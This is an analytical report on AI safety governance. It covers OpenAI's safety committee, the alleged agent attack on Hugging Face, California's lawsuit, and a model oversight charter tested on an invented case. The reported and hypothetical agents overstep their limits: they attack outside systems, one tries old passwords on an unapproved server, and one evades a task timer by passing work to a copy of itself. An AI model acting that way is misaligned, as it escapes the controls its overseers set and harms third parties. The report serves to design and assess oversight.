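The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI stopped much of its work on Astra but let training and evaluations continue if they met stricter security rules. Not For Private Gain objected that the company had always meant to update the framework before any model reached this level but had not done so. The group thought OpenAI was improvising Astra's safeguards.

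OpenAI can answer that it did specify safeguards, in public posts in August. The framework doesn't clearly require its own text to include them. But a company that writes safeguards for a model it has already built may choose ones that fit its launch date, which a framework is largely meant to prevent.

The Safety and Security Committee was the obvious body to decide whether the August posts were good enough. It had the authority to block the release and presumably reviewed it. OpenAI does not appear to have published what the committee asked for, whether it voted, or whether it approved the decision to resume training on 28 August.

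Public accounts also don't establish whether the committee, the Safety Advisory Group or Altman decided to hold back OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra in September. The decision may have been the committee's third formal intervention. Managers may instead have withdrawn the model because they expected the committee to refuse it, in which case the committee influenced the decision without acting. Or they may have thought the model was a bad product.

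### Overlapping boards, staff and unpublished terms

When Not For Private Gain reviewed the arrangement in September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors, all but Kolter, also sat on the corporation's board. The nonprofit is supposed to supervise the corporation, so those nine were supervising themselves. The committee's approval right comes from a contract between the nonprofit and the corporation, so largely the same people could agree on behalf of both parties to weaken it. They would have to send any material amendment to California's attorney general, who could then object.

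Several directors also have business ties to OpenAI. D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbot service Poe is a major OpenAI customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards on the day OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, run financial companies that use OpenAI's products. The corporation's board itself decides whether such ties compromise a director's independence.

The overlap has some merit. A member who sits on both boards hears about commercial plans early, and the mission-only rule binds directors on safety matters whichever board they are sitting on. But even with the same legal duty on both boards, a director goes from one meeting to the next knowing how much the company needs a launch. OpenAI must give directors who sit on both boards yearly training on this, partly from the corporation's own chief compliance officer.

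A bigger limitation may be that the committee's members are part-time and have no known staff. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly for grants and general operations, and in September it still had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the corporation "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization".

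The nonprofit could change this without the corporation's consent. Under the California Attorney General's agreement, the corporation must give the nonprofit, free of charge, the people and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, including access to OpenAI's models and research. If they disagree about what is needed, the nonprofit's board decides. If the committee really has no staff, the most likely reason is that the directors have not insisted on any. However, staff on loan from the corporation would have a conflict of interest, because they would expect to return to work for the managers they had been checking.

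The last criticism is about secrecy. Neither the 2024 written consent nor the contract is public, and OpenAI has not explained what it counts as a "safety and security" matter. The group wants to know, for example, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. If the definition is narrow, the committee's strong power could apply to very few decisions. Publishing the two documents would settle the question without revealing any model's weaknesses.

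### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee. He had led research on aligning language models at OpenAI and later became head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He helped develop the method of training models on human feedback that made chatbots such as ChatGPT possible.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and improve so quickly that people permanently lost control of them. He put the risk of such a loss at roughly 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and stressed that these numbers were his own beliefs, not the output of a precise model. He didn't think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

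Christiano fills a gap on the committee, where Kolter had been the only specialist in machine learning, serving beside a technology executive, a lawyer and a general. The two experts can check each other's reading of technical reports and divide long ones between them. Christiano is also more likely than most directors to know which questions about a training run the researchers hope to avoid.

The appointment may also meet an obligation to have, by late October 2026, at least one nonprofit director besides Kolter who serves only on the nonprofit's board. In September, Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI had not named one. Christiano seems to qualify under Delaware's version of the requirement, which calls for two such directors in all. California's version refers to a "current" director, which, read literally, means someone who was already on the nonprofit's board in October 2025 and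 would have to give up a seat on the corporation's board. It would be strange to reject a well-qualified newcomer for that reason, but the attorney general could fairly ask OpenAI to explain.

Christiano said that joining the committee was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices. He wanted the public to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. By that standard, the presence of one respected member is weak evidence about OpenAI's practices, particularly if the committee's proceedings stay confidential.

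### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. It names as defendants both the corporation and the Foundation, which the committee belongs to. No court has yet tested the allegations that follow.

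Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the attack on Hugging Face was therefore "entirely foreseeable". He accuses the company of breaking its internal policies and misleading the public about its safeguards. The complaint describes other attacks by OpenAI's agents, including one on foreign government databases that held health information. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

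That number might include incidents as different as an agent opening one forbidden web page and the attack on Hugging Face. The state says OpenAI refused to provide details of all the incidents. If even a quarter of them were serious, the committee should have received regular reports about loss of control well before July. What the committee received is therefore among the most useful things the case could reveal.

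Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He served a subpoena in September and alleges that the company has so far answered his demands with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. A company may have legitimate reasons to resist a broad subpoena, such as legal privilege or unrepaired security holes, and a judge can decide how much it must hand over.

The state supports its case against the nonprofit with a sentence about the "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control, and attributes the sentence to current and former employees. The same sentence appears in the statement that Christiano, the committee's newest member, made when he joined the nonprofit's board.

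Early coverage included no direct reply from OpenAI to the suit. CyberScoop asked the company for comment, but its article, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), included none. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* quoted earlier statements in which OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments, stronger controls on agents and faster intervention when models misbehave. On the day of the suit, OpenAI also announced the first phase of its embedded assessments by outside organisations.

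Those statements are an admission that the safeguards were inadequate, but not that OpenAI knew this beforehand or deceived anyone. The company's defence will probably depend on that distinction. The responders' advice of 27 June could help either side, because it shows that staff had noticed a problem but did not think it serious.

Bonta's office had negotiated the committee's powers 13 months earlier. The agreement entitles the office to meet senior members of the corporation every quarter and members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year. It doesn't provide for meetings with the Safety and Security Committee, so the office had no regular occasion to ask the directors whether they had heard about the message board.

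### The annual mission report

OpenAI also agreed to publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward its mission. The agreement doesn't fix a date, but the restructuring closed in late October 2025, so the first report was due around late October 2026. Not For Private Gain had seen none by September. OpenAI's safety posts up to 9 November don't include one, though the company could have published it elsewhere.

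The group wants the report to cover the committee's staff and budget, its part in the events before the Hugging Face attack, and the occasions on which it delayed a model. Disclosing the delays would do OpenAI almost no harm. Kolter has already given the number of formal requests in open court, and an attacker would learn very little about models already on sale from the date and length of each delay and what the company fixed in the meantime.

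## A model charter applied to one deployment

OpenAI has not published the contract that defines its safety committee's powers, so other companies can't copy the wording. The charter below is an example for a company that trains frontier models. A lawyer would need to add definitions and fit it to the company's bylaws.

| Clause | Text | Failure it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | The council exists to keep the company's AI models from causing severe harm to anyone. It does not weigh revenue, launch dates or the share price. | Members approve a dangerous model because a delay would be expensive. |
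| 2. Scope | This charter covers every model the company trains or runs, from the start of training, including use by staff. It covers any severe harm, whether or not the company's safety framework lists it. | A model does damage at a stage, or in a way, that no rule covered. |
| 3. Membership | The board committee appoints five members, at least three of them from outside the company, and only it may remove them. A member with an interest in a decision gives up the seat to an alternate who has read the file. | Managers who want a launch choose the people who judge it. |
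| 4. Information | Members may read any test result, log or message about a model and may question any employee in private. The officer certifies a file as complete only if it covers every tool and use in the request or names each gap. | Members rely on a summary that leaves out the awkward result. |
| 5. Triggers | The company tests a model each time the computing power spent on its training doubles, and before it gets new users, new tools, weaker safeguards or a public release. If the tests cannot rule out that it has reached a capability threshold, the next step needs the council's approval. | The people who want to go ahead decide that no review is necessary. |
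| 6. Voting | The council votes at least ten working days, and at most 30 days, after the officer certifies the file. Two objections block a request, but the council may approve a narrower one at the same meeting. | A hurried majority outvotes the members who noticed the problem. |
| 7. Default | Until the council approves a request, the model gets no more training, users or tools, and a missed deadline does not count as approval. If a safeguard fails, the company returns to the last approved arrangement that did not depend on it. | A team gets its way by waiting for the council to run out of time. |
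| 8. Stop authority | The officer or a deputy may restrict or halt any model at once on reasonable suspicion, and must tell the council within two hours. At least three members vote within 72 hours on whether the order stands, and only the council may approve a restart. | A model keeps doing damage while somebody looks for permission to stop it. |
| 9. Override | The chief executive may override a refusal only by signing a statement of the risk and the reasons, and must send it to all directors within 24 hours. The override takes effect after five working days unless the board cancels it. | An executive overrules the council, and the directors find out after an accident. |
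| 10. Records and publication | The company keeps the file, the votes and each member's reasons for ten years. It publishes a summary of each decision within 30 days and shows an outside reviewer whatever it leaves out. | Nobody can later establish what the council knew or who objected. |
| 11. Outside review | The board committee chooses an assessor, who checks every public release and every restart and reviews the council's decisions once a year. The council answers each adverse finding in writing before it votes. | The council hears only from people who depend on the company's managers. |
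| 12. Amendment | Changes need the board committee's consent and take effect 30 days after the company publishes them. They do not apply to a request already under review. | Managers change the rules to get a particular launch approved. |

### How published texts word the same points

The choice of a single verb can determine whether a body has any power. OpenAI tasked its first safety committee with "making recommendations", while the committee's successor can "require mitigation measures" under the agreement with the California Attorney General.

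Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies that signed the White House Accord have since committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. But they said only that they "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date, so they could miss it and still claim to have kept their word.

AI Council Toolkit's *AI Council Charter* defines a council's purpose as keeping the use of AI safe and in line with the organisation's "strategic objectives". A member could cite those objectives to support an early launch, so clause 1 excludes commercial reasons.

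Scope clauses differ in the dangers they list. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* currently focuses on three catastrophic risks: chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control. METR's example framework adds large-scale manipulation and requires the developer to look for further risks.

A right to see everything is of limited use to members who don't know what to ask for. METR's example helps by listing questions that the people overseeing risk should be able to answer. The questions include whether the company's internal models are far more capable than the public knows, how much computing power goes to projects that are secret even inside the company, and which bad behaviours developers trained away before release. A company could attach the list to clause 4.

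Clause 7, the default clause, is more specific than some industry wording because it settles in advance what action the company will take. Under *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a company that crosses a threshold without effective safeguards commits to "appropriate action such as restricting further development". The company still has to decide what is appropriate, probably while a launch is waiting.

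Published texts also differ on who makes the final decision. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, found no explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus that management defer to the board on releasing a model (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Clause 9 therefore names the person who may override the council and the people who may cancel the override.

Frameworks differ in how much power they give outside reviewers. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers that trail the leading companies, requires a third party to approve the safety case before a company trains its leading models further. An earlier version of METR's main example gives an outside reviewer a fixed number of days, left blank, to offer nonbinding feedback. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the company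 "may solicit and obtain input". Clause 11 is in between, since the council can't ignore the assessor's findings but still makes the decision without needing the assessor's approval.

Amendment clauses matter because companies rewrite these documents often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, five of them from 2026. OpenAI's nonprofit must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control. A material change to the safety committee's authority requires only "advance notice", with no minimum number of days, so a letter sent the evening before might be enough.

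Ambiguous wording can also lead to legal trouble. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that if OpenAI's rules were unclear, the company should have clarified them before the release. A company could state in its charter that when a rule is ambiguous, the stricter reading applies until the council settles the question.

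### 1 March: the agent reaches the threshold

In this invented case, a company was training an agent to find and repair faults in computer networks. Training began on 4 January 2027 and used computing power at a steady rate. The company tested the agent on 1 February and again on 1 March, by which time training had used twice as much computing power in total as it had at the first test.

The company had taken its threshold from METR's example. A model reaches it if it can solve, half the time, hacking problems that would take a typical expert eight hours. The agent solved 12 of 40 such problems in February and 22 in March. The charter already applied under its scope clause (2), although no customer had seen the agent.

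A score of 22 doesn't prove that the agent had reached the threshold. An agent with a true success rate of exactly 50% would score between 15 and 25 about 92% of the time. The company could therefore be reasonably confident that the agent was below the threshold only if it scored 14 or lower, and that it had reached the threshold only if it scored 26 or higher. The trigger clause (5) applied at 22 because the company could not rule out that the agent had reached the threshold. If the clause had required proof that the agent "has reached" it, the team could have continued without a review.

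The timing of the test depended on the same clause. METR's template for developers behind the frontier calls for a full evaluation after a fourfold increase in computing power. With that interval, the next test would have come on 26 April, eight weeks later.

About 120 researchers had been trying out the agent on the company's network. On the afternoon of 1 March, the officer used the stop clause (8) to restrict the agent to 12 testers in a sealed network. The council confirmed the restriction on 3 March.

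Training paused under the default clause (7). METR's template would have let it continue for up to four weeks while the company confirmed its security, if an approved safety case covered the extra training. By 29 March the agent would have had 50% more training, without anyone knowing how much better it had become at hacking.

### 4 March: the evidence file has a gap

On 4 March the team asked to give the agent to 300 engineers, with internet access and a tool for logging in to other machines. None of the tests in its file had used the login tool. The officer refused to certify the file under the information clause (4).

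The team supplied the missing results on 11 March. But the engineers planned to leave the agent working overnight, and no test had lasted longer than eight hours. Longer tests would have taken another month, so the team noted in the file that longer runs were untested, and the officer certified the file that day. The voting clause (6) then made 25 March the earliest date for a decision.

If the ten working days had started when the team first delivered the file, the council could have voted on 18 March. Members would have had five working days instead of ten to review the login results, and the team would have gained a week by handing in an incomplete file.

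### 25 March: two members object

One council member managed some of the engineers who would use the agent, so an alternate took her seat under the membership clause (3). The alternate and one other member objected because nobody had tested overnight use. The head of engineering had written that each week of delay cost $1 million, but the purpose clause (1) kept that figure out of the discussion.

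Two objections were enough to block the request. If the charter had left the seat empty, there would have been only one objection, and all 300 engineers would have received the agent. The request would also have passed under the AI Council Toolkit template, which suggests a majority vote when members can't reach consensus. Three of the five members were in favour.

The council then considered a narrower request, and only one member objected. It approved the agent for 25 engineers until 6 May, on four conditions:

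- No task could run for more than eight hours.
- The agent could log in only to machines on an approved list.
- An engineer had to confirm each login.
- A monitor had to watch every session.

The council also let training resume in a sealed network, with a new test every two weeks.

The head of engineering asked the chief executive to override the refusal. Under the override clause (9), she would have had to sign a statement that overnight use was untested and send it to every director. If she had signed on 26 March, the override would have taken effect on 2 April, unless the board cancelled it first. She decided not to override the refusal. If the charter had let her name a designee to make the final decision, as OpenAI's framework does, a vice president could have approved the full request that evening.

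### 13 April: the officer halts the agent

At 3:10 a.m. on Tuesday 13 April, the monitor raised an alarm. The agent had found old passwords in a file and was trying them on a supplier's server, which was not on the approved list. It was making six attempts a minute, and no engineer had confirmed any of them.

The deputy on duty halted every copy of the agent at 3:25 under the stop clause (8), after 90 attempts, none of which had succeeded. She notified the council at 4:40, and three members voted the next day to keep the halt in force.

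In METR's example, the head of research or product, or a manager they designate, is responsible for responding to serious incidents, including stopping a model. That executive also owns the risk and may need the model to keep working. If the deputy had needed approval from a head of research who arrived at 8:30 a.m., the agent could have made 1,920 attempts.

Investigators found that the agent had been on the same task for 11 hours. An engineer had paused and resumed the task, which restarted the timer. The records clause (10) helped because two members had recorded their worries about long tasks. With only a record of the votes, investigators would have had less reason to ask whether the timer was the only fault or the task's length had also affected the agent's behaviour.

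The council made its approval depend on a time limit, but no clause in the charter required anyone to test the limit before the engineers started work. A company could fix this weakness by adding that an approval takes effect only after each technical condition has passed a test.

### 30 April: the council decides on a restart

The team repaired the timer. Engineers from another department then tried 200 times to make a task run past eight hours, and every attempt failed. The officer certified the restart file on Friday 16 April, so the council could vote on 30 April.

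The outside review clause (11) required an independent check before the council voted on a restart. The assessor found that the agent could pass the unfinished part of a task to a second copy of itself, which started with a new timer. The team replied that it could not fix this before the vote. Two members objected to the restart, and the council refused it. Instead, the council allowed tests in the sealed network, including the overnight tests that had been missing since March.

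If the charter had provided only that the company "may" seek outside input, the managers might have skipped the assessor to save time. The members would then have seen 200 successful tests and no failures.

Clause 12, which governs amendments, also affected the result. On 15 April the head of engineering had proposed raising the number of objections needed to block a request from two to three. METR's template requires a committee to approve changes at least two weeks before the company adopts them. If the board committee had agreed at once under that rule, the change could have applied from 29 April, and two objections on 30 April would not have stopped the restart. Clause 12 delayed the change until at least 15 May and kept it from applying to the pending request.

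### A shorter charter for companies that buy their AI

A small company that deploys someone else's model needs much less than this. Suppose a property management firm with 25 employees buys an agent that answers tenants' messages and pays repair bills of up to $200. The firm can't test the agent during training or see how the supplier trained it.

The firm can drop the training tests in clause 5 and the fixed review periods in clause 6. Two people can replace the five-member council. The override clause has little use if the owner is one of the two. The firm can also do without published summaries and its own outside assessor, though it should ask whether anyone independent has tested the supplier's product. A separate purpose clause is unnecessary for decisions this small.

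The firm should keep scope, information, triggers, the default, stop authority and records. Its whole charter could read:

1. These rules cover every AI system that can reach our customers' data, our money or our equipment, including free tools that employees sign up for themselves.
2. We get the supplier's safety information before we start, and ask for notice before it changes the model.
3. Two named people must agree before a system gets a new model version, tool, spending limit or group of customers. One of them must not work on the project.
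4. Unless both agree, nothing changes, and the same applies to these rules.
5. Any employee may switch a system off, and only the two named people may switch it back on.
6. We keep a list of our AI systems and a short note of every approval, alarm and stop.

The third rule would apply if the firm wanted to raise the agent's payment limit from $200 to $2,000. At 30 bills a day, the most it could wrongly pay out in a day would rise from $6,000 to $60,000. The second person might agree on condition that an employee checks every bill above $500.

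For the fifth rule to work, employees must be able to cut off the agent's access to the bank account themselves, because the supplier's support line may be closed on a Saturday. The firm also needs to watch for silent updates, since a supplier can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. If the supplier lets customers stay on a fixed version, the firm should do so. Otherwise it could run the same 20 old bills, with known answers, through the agent every week.

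The list of systems in the sixth rule comes from the AI Council Toolkit template, whose yearly report includes an inventory of the organisation's AI. Small firms can easily lose track of a trial account that still has access to their email.

A small company that removes the supplier's safeguards, or lets a model control equipment that could injure someone, should restore the outside review and add people with technical knowledge to its council. If it starts training its own models, METR's template for developers behind the frontier is a better starting point. The template begins with cheap benchmark tests and adds stricter rules as the models approach the frontier. Even at the early stage, it requires one named person to be responsible, a way for employees to report breaches anonymously, and a yearly outside audit.
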